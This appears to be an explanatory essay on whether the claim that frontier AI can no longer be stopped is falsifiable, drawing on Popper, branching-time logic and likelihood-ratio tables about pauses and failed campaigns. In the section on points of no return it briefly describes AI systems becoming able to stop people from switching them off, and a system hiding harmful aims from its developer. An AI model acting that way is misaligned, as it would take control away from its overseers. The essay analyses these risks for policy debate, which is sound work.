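# Can the claim that AI development is already irreversible be proved wrong?

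## What it means to say AI can no longer be stopped

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build these systems by training neural networks on very large numbers of specialised chips. Some people want governments to stop AI from advancing further, mainly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task and that people might be unable to control. Others reply that it is too late, and that AI will now keep advancing whatever anyone does.

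The argument intensified in 2026. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) lists some of that year's appeals to slow AI development or prepare for a pause. In July, over 200 Nobel laureates joined the Vatican in urging the world to slow AI development. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare a way to pause development later if needed.

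People who call AI unstoppable may mean that nobody has stopped it, that nobody will, or that nobody can. The first claim is a matter of record, and hardly anyone disputes it. The second is a forecast about what governments and companies will choose. The third is a much stronger claim, about what they are able to do. The first two could both be true even if governments and companies still had the power to stop AI.

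Only the claim that nobody can stop AI counts as the *irreversibility claim*, which is that, as of a stated date, nothing people could feasibly do would stop frontier AI from advancing to a stated outcome. The opposite, the *stoppability claim*, is that at least one feasible course of action would still stop that advance. A *point of no return* is the moment after which the irreversibility claim is true, whether or not anyone notices. A *halt* is a deliberate stop to the advance of frontier AI across all leading developers. This excludes a pause by one company, a slowdown, and a stall because researchers have run out of ideas.

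The irreversibility claim depends heavily on what "feasibly" means. If it covers anything physically possible, the claim is almost certainly false in 2026, since governments could cut the power to the large data centres if they were determined enough. If it covers only what governments are willing to do this year, "cannot" means only "will not", and the claim loses most of its interest. A usable definition falls somewhere between these and counts an action as feasible if the people who would have to take it have the means, and could come to choose it in circumstances that might really arise. People could still disagree about how far-fetched those circumstances may be, and probably no definition will settle that entirely.

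### What people call unstoppable

The stated outcome matters as much as the word "feasibly", because people attach the idea of irreversibility to quite different things.

The claim that AI can no longer be stopped is easiest to defend for today's models. Developers have published the weights of many of them (the learned numbers that make a model work), and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it. No government is likely to collect every copy. Campaigners for a ban on further development can accept this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. On the book's website, under the heading *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they explain that a ban could leave ChatGPT in place, though it would change less often. Governments would have to check that nobody was using AI chips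 to develop more capable systems, and better checks would allow more of the present uses to continue.

Widespread use of AI is a separate matter from its development. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits describes how promoters tell firms, scientists and teachers that they must adopt AI or fall behind. He answers with the example of smartphones, which Americans accepted as a fact of life until evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers and school districts began to ban them. This is a fair reply to the promoters, because it shows people retreating from a technology that had seemed permanent. But it is only weak evidence that frontier AI development can be stopped, since banning phones in schools does not prevent engineers from designing better ones.

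The frontier will keep advancing only if people keep supplying new training runs, chips and research. Most advocates of a halt want to end this advance. For superintelligence to arrive, it must also be technically possible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-term predictions about AI, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set this as one of two conditions for a technology-driven transformation of humanity. The other is that current trends in technology continue, and a halt would break the trend. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, it will never arrive, but not because anyone stopped it. Governments could also conceivably delay superintelligence for decades while the frontier advanced slowly every year.

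Loss of human control is different from all of these. Superintelligence could in principle stay under human control, and people could lose control to less capable systems. So proving that the frontier will keep advancing would not show whether humans will stay in control.

### Hard and soft points of no return

Writers on AI risk sometimes distinguish two points of no return. The *hard* one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The *soft* one comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships depend on them. Writers who draw this distinction think the soft point is roughly as difficult to undo as the hard one, and likely to come first. A small early sign of the soft point came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, as it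 released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers because so many users were fond of it.

The hard version is the claim that people cannot stop AI. The soft version is harder to classify. In one formulation, people could in theory switch the systems off, but too little geopolitical will remains for them to do it. But political will can return, since a government with no interest in restraint this year may gain one after an accident, a wave of unemployment, or an election. If a society can cross back over the line, it should not be called a point of no return. Axios' *First look*, a news report from July 2026, gives this objection some support, as it described a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

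Defenders of the soft version may reply that they mean AI interests have captured so much of public life that no independent will to govern is left, not just that nobody currently wants to restrain AI. That would be a point of no return, but it is a far bigger claim than the one they started with, and weak support for regulation in any given year is poor evidence for it. They would have to show that a state can no longer change course in the ordinary ways, and several of these still look possible. The leader of a nuclear-armed power could decide that superintelligence must not be built and press other governments to negotiate. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a party that promised to stop it. Either event could produce the will to govern AI, though neither guarantees success, since a small group might carry on in secret.

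A point of no return can also come long before the outcome it leads to. Suppose a developer spends too little on checking a new system and so never discovers the system's harmful aims. The point of no return may then have been the budget decision, made years before anything visibly went wrong. Where the point falls also depends on whose actions one counts. Two governments acting together may be able to prevent an outcome that no single company could, which is why the irreversibility claim is about what "people" could do rather than what any one actor could do.

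### Who says what

The best-known phrase comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. The image suggests that there is no going back, but Altman never writes that governments or companies could not stop AI. He describes AI progress that has begun to speed up further progress, because researchers use AI to do AI research faster and the economic value of AI drives the building of more infrastructure for it. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, and predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating. He also leaves some decisions to society, such as the broad bounds within which people may use the technology.

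Nine days later, a Fortune column, *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), interpreted the phrase in the same way, as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Writers on the technological singularity have also long used "event horizon" for a limit to prediction, which has nothing to do with whether AI can be stopped. Anyone who cites Altman in support of the irreversibility claim is relying on a metaphor.

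Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar argument in a November 2026 essay. According to Faisal (2026) in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, Wang thinks developers have probably got past the most difficult step towards smarter-than-human AI, and that what people choose to do in the coming year will have large consequences. Within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting the essay in support of a ban. They could do so without contradiction, because a person can forecast that something is coming and still believe that people could prevent it.

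Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue outright in *The future of AI is already written* that AI cannot be stopped. They founded Mechanize, a company devoted to automating all work, and wrote in October 2025 that efforts to block or steer technology "will only delay the inevitable". The outcome they consider inevitable is the full automation of human labour, not superintelligence or loss of control. They infer this from physical constraints and economic incentives, an inference that critics such as Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reject. If those forces always fixed the path, people could never have left it, so humanity did not pass a point of no return in 2025 or any other year. Someone who thinks the world missed its chance in, say, 2023 would also accept that AI development is irreversible today, but for largely different reasons.

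August's October 2026 essay in Noema has "Unstoppable" in its title, and according to its subtitle, slowing the race may not be possible. The essay's argument is milder. August writes that no company or country can risk stopping first, so a pause "most likely will not come". This is a forecast based on the danger of stopping first, and it leaves open whether everyone could stop together. August proposes regulating the race instead. Developers would register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and independent auditors would have access to testing environments as well as released products. Fisher and Severini found a similar divide among people who expect AI to transform society, between those they call strong transformationalists, who think the change is inevitable, and weak ones, who think it is likely.

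A middle position is that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In July 2026, Axios attributed this position to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The position is coherent, but it is doubtful that the group holds it. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and recommending a ten-year delay does not imply that a longer one is impossible. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the group told a critic that a stricter alternative, Plan S, was a serious proposal and might even be better than the plan they had recommended. Another participant described Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

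Others think a halt is both possible and urgent. Anthony Aguirre (2025) wrote in *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep The Future Human* that AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, "is not inevitable". In September 2026 Time published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, in which the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The phrase "While We Still Can" implies that the option may expire. On this view, AI development can still be stopped today but could pass a point of no return.

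Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress", because governments already restrict nuclear fission, new drugs, house building and even hairdressing, in many cases far too tightly in their view. They think what humanity lacks is an understanding of the danger. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, was still calling for immediate action a year after the book came out. The precedents show that governments can slow a technology when they care to, but not that they can stop one. Hairdressing, for example, continues under licensing rules. Most of these restrictions are also national, whereas a halt to frontier AI would have to bind every leading developer in every country.

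August and Miotti could agree about every event up to the end of 2026, and even that a pause is unlikely, since Miotti's appeal requires him only to believe that governments still have the power to act. The open question between them and the founders of Mechanize is whether governments have that power, and a list of what governments have failed to do does not directly answer it.

### How evidence could bear on the dispute

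A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. If someone at a bus stop says that the last bus has gone, the arrival of another bus would prove the claim false. The claim that a bus will come eventually isn't falsifiable in this way, because however long the person waits, a bus could still come later.

Most evidence is less conclusive than an arriving bus. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one claim over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Suppose that buses come every twenty minutes while the service is running, and that the traveller reached the stop at a random moment. Ten minutes go by with no bus. The probability of this is 1 if the last bus has gone and 1/2 if the service is still running, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour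 of the last bus having gone.

One revises an opinion by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio. A traveller starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the last bus has gone, a probability of 20%. Ten minutes without a bus give a ratio of 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, or about 33%. After eighteen minutes, the chance of seeing no bus from a running service is only 1/10, so the ratio is 10, the odds are 10 to 4, and the probability is about 71%. If buses ran only once an hour, the chance of seeing none in ten minutes would be 5/6 even with the service running, and the ratio would be only 1.2. The traveller would then learn almost nothing from a ten-minute wait, because usually no bus would come in that time anyway.

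Whether anything could refute the irreversibility claim matters in practice, because a person who is certain of it has no reason to try to stop AI. If everyone with the power to try shares that certainty, nobody tries, AI advances, and events match the claim whether it was true or not. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of customers who wrongly believe that their bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in AI's future can work in a similar way, because people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there before their competitors. Barnett and colleagues, whose essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or to wait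 for others to begin it.

Only near-certainty has this effect, however. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI can no longer be stopped, and who fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, still has a strong reason to act on the other 10%. Even someone who is certain might want to delay it, and Barnett and colleagues grant that delay may be possible. Eisikovits recommends asking who is claiming that AI is inevitable and why, since AI companies make their money from a technology that customers see as necessary. That is a reason to examine the claim closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Rejecting the irreversibility claim if it is true would also do harm, because campaigners would spend years pursuing an impossible halt instead of working for the registers and audits that August wants.

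## Which claim a lasting halt would refute

Both claims are about many possible futures, only one of which will happen. The irreversibility claim is that frontier AI reaches a stated outcome, X, in every feasible future that begins at a stated date, t. The stoppability claim is that people prevent X in at least one of those futures. For example, let t be 1 January 2026 and let X be the arrival of superintelligence by the end of 2035.

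A claim about every member of a group is *universal*, and a claim that at least one member fits a description is *existential*. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) emphasized this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one black swan proves "all swans are white" false, but failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Popper also pointed out that a universal law amounts to a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine" and would be refuted by a single working machine.

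The irreversibility claim is that there is no feasible way to stop AI before it reaches superintelligence. A halt that began before that point and lasted beyond 2035 would refute this claim and prove the stoppability claim.

Continued AI progress would refute neither the claim that AI is unstoppable nor the claim that governments could stop it. If superintelligence arrives in 2033, some people will conclude that nothing could have prevented it. Others will reply that governments had the power and never used it, or used it badly, and they could give the same reply after any number of failed treaties. Superintelligence is more likely to arrive if AI is unstoppable, so its arrival should still shift opinion somewhat toward that view.

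Popper counted only falsifiable theories as scientific, so by his standard the irreversibility claim is the more scientific of the two. But he did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or false, and falsifiability alone is not evidence that a claim is true.

A halt would also be hard to confirm in practice. Popper wanted the statements that refute a theory to report something at a particular place and time, such as a black swan on a certain lake today. The statement that frontier AI has halted is instead a universal claim that no leading developer anywhere is advancing it, and one secret data centre would make it false. Inspectors could gather a great deal of evidence for a halt, but no single observation could establish it. Popper accepted that scientists must at some stage decide to accept an observation, and he compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which a court can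 later overturn. A finding that the world had stopped developing AI would be a similar decision, and governments would be wise to stay open to revising it.

### One past and many futures

In 1958 Saul Kripke wrote to the philosopher Arthur Prior with a sketch of time as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes the theory that Prior and others developed from it. Each point on the tree is a moment, and each complete path along the branches is a *history*, or whole course of events. Paths divide only towards the future, so every moment has one past and many possible futures. An event is still possible at a moment if it lies ahead on some path through that moment. Prior thought philosophers too rarely asked when something was possible.

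On this picture, the irreversibility claim is that every feasible path through t leads to X, written in these logics as □F X, "it is settled that X will happen". The stoppability claim is ◇G¬X, "it is still possible that X will never happen". Prior favoured a very strong reading of "will", on which nothing is truly going to happen until it is so "present in its causes" as to be "beyond stopping". Someone using the word that way could not predict superintelligence without also calling it unstoppable. Most logicians reject this reading because it erases the difference between what will happen and what will inevitably happen. The same difference separates August, who forecasts that no pause will come, from the founders of Mechanize, who think no lasting pause could.

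People follow only one of the possible paths. If it leads to X, they learn that X was possible, which hardly anyone had denied, but they learn nothing directly about the other paths. If they avoid X by stopping AI, they show that a path without X exists, which is enough to refute the claim that every path leads to X.

If governments stop AI in 2030 and the halt outlasts the deadline, the irreversibility claim was false in 2030, and also in 2026 and 2023, because the path to that halt ran through those years. But even if governments try everything in 2030 and nothing works, AI may still have been stoppable in 2026. A proof that it was unstoppable by 2030 would leave that question open, since the last path that avoided X may have branched off in 2028 or in the spring of 2030. Anyone who puts the point of no return early is therefore making a bolder claim than someone who puts it late.

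Under the definition of "feasible" used here, a halt in 2030 would show that AI was stoppable in 2026, even if the halt depended on something nobody had in 2026, such as a reliable way to detect hidden data centres, or on a frightening accident that changed public opinion. The definition covers circumstances that might really arise, and these did arise. Other definitions are possible. Logicians sometimes restrict a tree to a chosen set of admissible histories, and a defender of the irreversibility claim could likewise exclude futures that depend on a lucky accident. That would be a narrower but respectable claim, provided that its defender announced the exclusion before the accident.

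### Why "eventually" never fails

So far X has had a deadline. Without one, the irreversibility claim is that superintelligence will eventually arrive in every feasible future. A halt of ten or even fifty years does not contradict this, because superintelligence could still arrive afterwards. This is why Barnett and colleagues' view that resistance can only cause delay cannot be refuted.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in a more exact setting. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) analyses two sorts of requirement for a program. A *safety* property is that some bad thing never happens, such as two processes simultaneously entering a part of the program reserved for one. A *liveness* property is that some good thing eventually happens, such as a waiting process getting its turn to enter. If a program violates a safety property, it does so after a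 finite number of steps, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. But no finite record of a program's behaviour can prove that it violates a liveness property, because however long the process has waited, its turn could still come.

"Superintelligence will come eventually" has the form of a liveness property, whether or not its arrival would be good. It has no deadline, so no halt, however long, can refute it. If the claim that AI can be stopped means that people can prevent superintelligence forever, no halt will ever last long enough to prove it. Popper's asymmetry between falsification and verification therefore helps neither side unless the claims have deadlines.

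RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* explain why engineers prove only that a program finishes "eventually", even though they want it to finish within, say, 100 years. A proof with a time limit would require distracting assumptions about timing. People arguing about AI are not trying to prove a theorem, so they don't have this reason to leave out a deadline. If they say "by the end of 2035", the claim can fail on 1 January 2036.

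### When AI stops but nobody stopped it

AI development could also stall, so that the deadline passes without X even though nobody prevented it. Investors might run out of money, or researchers might reach a physical limit on what their methods can do. A stall would make the claim "every feasible future leads to superintelligence by 2035" false, but it wouldn't show that campaigners could have halted AI. The two claims are exact opposites only if AI would reach X when left alone. A stall would show that it wouldn't, so it would be sensible to void the dispute, as a bookmaker voids bets on a cancelled match.

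*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) lists economic constraints, regulatory pressure and diminishing returns among the factors that could slow investment and lead to a plateau. Of these, only regulatory pressure could amount to a halt, and only if regulators meant to stop AI. The paper also warns that periods of apparent stagnation in AI have ended in rapid advances. A halt that coincided with a plateau would therefore be hard to judge. A ban on frontier training would be easy to keep while nobody knew how to train a better model, so it would not be properly tested until somebody learned how.

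The best way to tell a halt from a stall is probably to check whether the rules are holding anyone back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. In a real halt of AI development, the rules would keep people with money, chips and promising ideas from using them. Some would lobby to lift the ban and some would smuggle chips, while in a stall nobody would bother to do either.

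Even with this test, the historical cases are disputable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses solar geoengineering, which might provide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research into it. This may not show much restraint, because the benefits would be spread across the world and it is unclear who could have collected enough of them to be tempted. The same doubt applies to the vaccine makers that did not deliberately infect volunteers with Covid to speed up their trials. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, a halt to AI would be better evidence of restraint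 than either of those precedents.

Nuclear power is hard to classify because restraint turned into a stall. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight raised the cost of building plants in the United States tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power remained too expensive to compete in many places. If governments stopped frontier AI on purpose and the industry then withered as its researchers took other jobs, this should still count as a halt, because a deliberate decision would have caused the decline. The halt would also be unusually likely to last, since fewer people would be pushing to end it.

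### When nobody is left to keep the record

Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect the basic disagreements about AI risk to be settled until it is too late to change course.

If X is human extinction, the irreversibility claim could still turn out to be false, because the deadline could pass with people alive and AI halted, but nobody would be left to see it turn out to be true. This distorts any tally of past predictions. Every forecast of human extinction so far has failed, but any surviving society would find the same in its records, however great the danger had been.

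Choosing an earlier outcome that people would live to see, such as the resumption of banned training runs, solves this problem. But proving that nobody can prevent those runs would not prove that nobody can prevent extinction, because people might still keep control of the systems the runs produced.

### Testing a possibility without waiting for it

Researchers could find strong evidence against the stoppability claim without observing every possible future, because governments have a limited number of ways to stop AI. They could withhold chips or electricity, forbid large training runs, or agree with their rivals to stop and then check that everyone had. Researchers can examine these means one at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to check compliance with restrictions ranging from a mild limit on the size of new training runs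 to a complete stop. If no method of checking could work, no treaty that depended on checking could work either. If all the other means failed in similar ways, the stoppability claim would be hard to defend.

The argument is weak because it needs a complete list of means. Chemists looked in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict its properties, and their earlier failures showed only that they had been looking in the wrong way. A list drawn up in 2026 would omit any means people invent in 2029. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. This counts against confidence on both sides, since nobody can foresee a new way to find hidden data centres or a new way to train powerful AI without large data centres.

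Nobody would need a complete list if a law ruled out every means at once, as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine. Barnett and colleagues offer something like this when they argue from physical constraints and economic incentives. Popper would have called what they describe a trend rather than a law. Trends can reverse when the conditions behind them change, and he named technical progress as one that people mistake for a law. Some philosophers reply that he never showed that laws of social development are impossible. They may be right, but anyone who relies on such a law still has to state it and test it on something other than AI.

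*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a more promising indirect test. It presents an economic model of two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI, though each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause is sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. The payoffs are assumptions and the numbers are illustrative, so the model cannot show whether a real pause would last, but it identifies costs that researchers could try to measure before anyone attempted one.

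### How long a halt must last

If the deadline is decades away, people will want to judge a halt long before then, and they can use the likelihood ratio to do so. Suppose, using invented rates, that halts break at a rate of 0.5 a year if AI is unstoppable and 0.05 a year if it is not. A halt with a constant breaking rate r lasts at least t years with probability e^(−rt), so the likelihood ratio in favour of stoppability is e^(−0.05t) divided by e^(−0.5t), or e^(0.45t). The last column of the table shows how someone who began with a 20% belief in stoppability should revise it.

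| Halt has lasted | Probability if unstoppable | Probability if stoppable | Likelihood ratio | Belief in stoppability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 95% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 2 years | 37% | 90% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 5 years | 8% | 78% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 61% | 90 | 96% |

A one-year halt is weak evidence, because even a halt that was bound to fail would usually last that long. A ten-year halt would persuade most doubters. The start of a halt would also be evidence. If the leading developers were four times as likely to all begin a halt in a world where AI is stoppable as in one where it isn't, every ratio in the table would be four times as large.

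At either of these constant rates, every halt eventually breaks down, after an average of two years at the higher rate and twenty at the lower. "Stoppable" here can therefore mean only that people can stop AI development for a long time, which is another reason to name a deadline.

A break in the halt supports irreversibility only if it comes early. At any given moment, an unstoppable technology is ten times as likely as a stoppable one to break free, but each year the halt has already lasted is evidence that the technology is stoppable. A break after one year favours irreversibility by a ratio of about 6.4. The two effects cancel out at 5.1 years, and a break after seven years favours stoppability by about 2.3.

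The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. At the invented rates, a halt that ended after nearly three years would favour irreversibility by a little under 3. But in 1963 the two countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and they kept to it while continuing to test underground. Anyone who had concluded in 1961 that nobody could stop atmospheric tests would have been wrong, though the same conclusion about nuclear weapons development would have been easier to defend.

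It also matters when the counting starts and why it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on the computing power used for training would not by itself pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A treaty with such a limit could be in force for years before any halt began. A pause by one company, such as OpenAI's in 2026, does not start the count either. Finke also distinguishes the planned relaxation of an agreement from a country's withdrawal before the agreement has achieved its purpose. Only withdrawal counts as a break. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. If the restart came on schedule, the halt would have lasted five years, giving a ratio of 9.5, and the restart would favour neither claim. Observers would have to check whether governments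 had given in to pressure and called it a planned relaxation.

The result depends heavily on the invented rates. Suppose we are unsure how fast halts would break if AI is unstoppable, and give equal weight to rates of 0.5 and 0.1 a year. The ratio after ten years then falls from 90 to about 3.2, because a long halt is much less surprising at the lower rate. Someone determined to believe in irreversibility could choose an even lower rate after the fact, so both sides should write down their rates before a halt begins.

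The rates may also rise with time. In Gan's example, the stock of computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The lagging country could catch up in 12 months at the start but in only 5.74 months after two years, which leaves its rival less time to respond. The pause stops being sustainable when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, or at month 25.5 if both countries also carry out verified safety research. On these numbers, a pause that had held for a year would not yet have reached its hardest period.

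Better algorithms could have a similar effect. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long halt, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued through five years of a halt, a forbidden training run would need only 1/243 as much computation and would be much easier to hide. The proposal treats sudden jumps as even more worrying, because a steady decline would at least give warning that the agreement was becoming unstable.

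The likelihood ratio depends only on the gap between the two rates, added up over the life of the halt, so rising rates change it only if they change that total. If both rates climb by 0.1 a year with each year that passes, the gap stays the same and ten years of halt still give a ratio of 90, but the probability that a halt lasts that long in a stoppable world drops from 61% to 0.4%. The halt would almost certainly fail within the ten years under either claim, so its failure alone would be almost no evidence for either one.

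Suppose instead that both rates start at 0.05 and only the rate for an unstoppable world climbs, again by 0.1 a year. The ratio becomes e^(0.05t²), which is 1.05 after one year, 3.5 after five and 148 after ten. The early years of such a halt would provide very little evidence. Most of it would come from the later years, when cheating had become easy and still nobody had managed it.

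## What failed attempts to slow AI show

Frontier AI has never halted, so nobody has a real halt to time. What people do have is a record of campaigns and bills that came to nothing, and some conclude from it that AI is unstoppable. Their argument has three premises:

1. People have repeatedly tried to stop frontier AI.
2. Every attempt has failed.
3. If people were able to stop AI, at least one of these attempts would probably have succeeded.

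The argument depends on the third premise, which usually goes unstated. Knocking would not open even an unlocked door, so ten visitors who knock and get no answer have not shown that the door is locked.

Even if all three premises are true, they give only limited support to the claim that AI is irreversible. If at least one attempt would probably have succeeded were AI stoppable, then the probability that every attempt would fail is below 1/2 if AI is stoppable and 1 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 2. Someone who began with a 10% belief in irreversibility might therefore end at about 18%, and could accept every premise and still think that people can stop AI.

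### Three efforts

The best-known effort is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute published it in March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, but they did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune a week after the letter, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

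The open letter calling for a six-month pause had no legal force, and no pause followed. In Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), an interview six months later, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and he thought the letter was a great success in that respect. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists events from those six months, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained, "No new laws have passed."

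California's Senate Bill 1047 came much closer to having legal force, passing the state legislature in August 2024. The bill would have made developers of large models liable for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). It would also have required them to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). OpenAI and many others in the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

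In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He did not argue that AI was unstoppable, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

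If Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 1047, companies would have kept training frontier models, but with more safeguards. His veto is therefore very weak evidence about whether governments can stop AI. If anything, the episode suggests that governments could pass stronger laws than they have. The legislature passed the bill, and it needed only Newsom's signature to become law in a state that, by his count, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

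In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By August 2026 the Statement had 134,015 signatures. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

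The Statement has no legal force either, and it does not set a deadline or say who should impose the prohibition. Its signatories disagree about what it calls for. One of them described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

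By December 2026 no government had imposed such a prohibition, though several bills to restrict frontier AI were pending in the US Congress. It is too early to call the Statement a failure, and because it sets no deadline, there may never be a clear point at which to do so. It is also the only one of the three efforts that aimed at anything like a halt, since the letter's signatories wanted a six-month pause and the Californian legislators wanted safeguards. The record therefore contains far fewer attempts to stop AI than the first premise suggests.

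### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose someone thinks AI development is equally likely to be irreversible or stoppable. If it is irreversible, every effort to stop it fails. Let q be the probability that an effort fails even though AI is stoppable. The likelihood ratio is then 1/q, and after one failure this person should assign irreversibility a probability of 1/(1 + q).

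Even if AI development were reversible, a petition would nearly always fail to stop it, so let q, the probability of failure in that case, be 98%. One failure then raises belief in irreversibility from 50% to 50.5%. If the petitions' chances of success were independent, ten would all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and ten failures would raise the belief from 50% to about 55%.

Real efforts are rarely so independent. Perhaps all ten failed because governments did not yet take the danger seriously. In the extreme case, this one cause has a 98% chance of being present, and it makes all ten petitions fail when present and none when absent. Ten failures are then no more evidence than one, and raise the belief only to about 50.5%. The three efforts above fall between full independence and this extreme. The same institute organised two of them, and all three came within three years,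 largely in the same country.

A *serious attempt* is an effort that would probably succeed if stopping AI development were possible, judged before anyone knows the result. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments to stop frontier training, with inspectors in each other's data centres, might qualify. Suppose such an agreement had a 40% chance of failing even if AI development could be stopped. Its failure would raise belief in irreversibility to about 71%. About 45 independent petitions would have to fail to raise it as much.

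| What failed | Probability if AI is stoppable | Likelihood ratio | Belief in irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One petition | 98% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Ten independent petitions | 82% | 1.22 | 55% |
| Ten petitions with one shared cause | 98% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| One serious attempt | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Two independent serious attempts | 16% | 6.25 | 86% |

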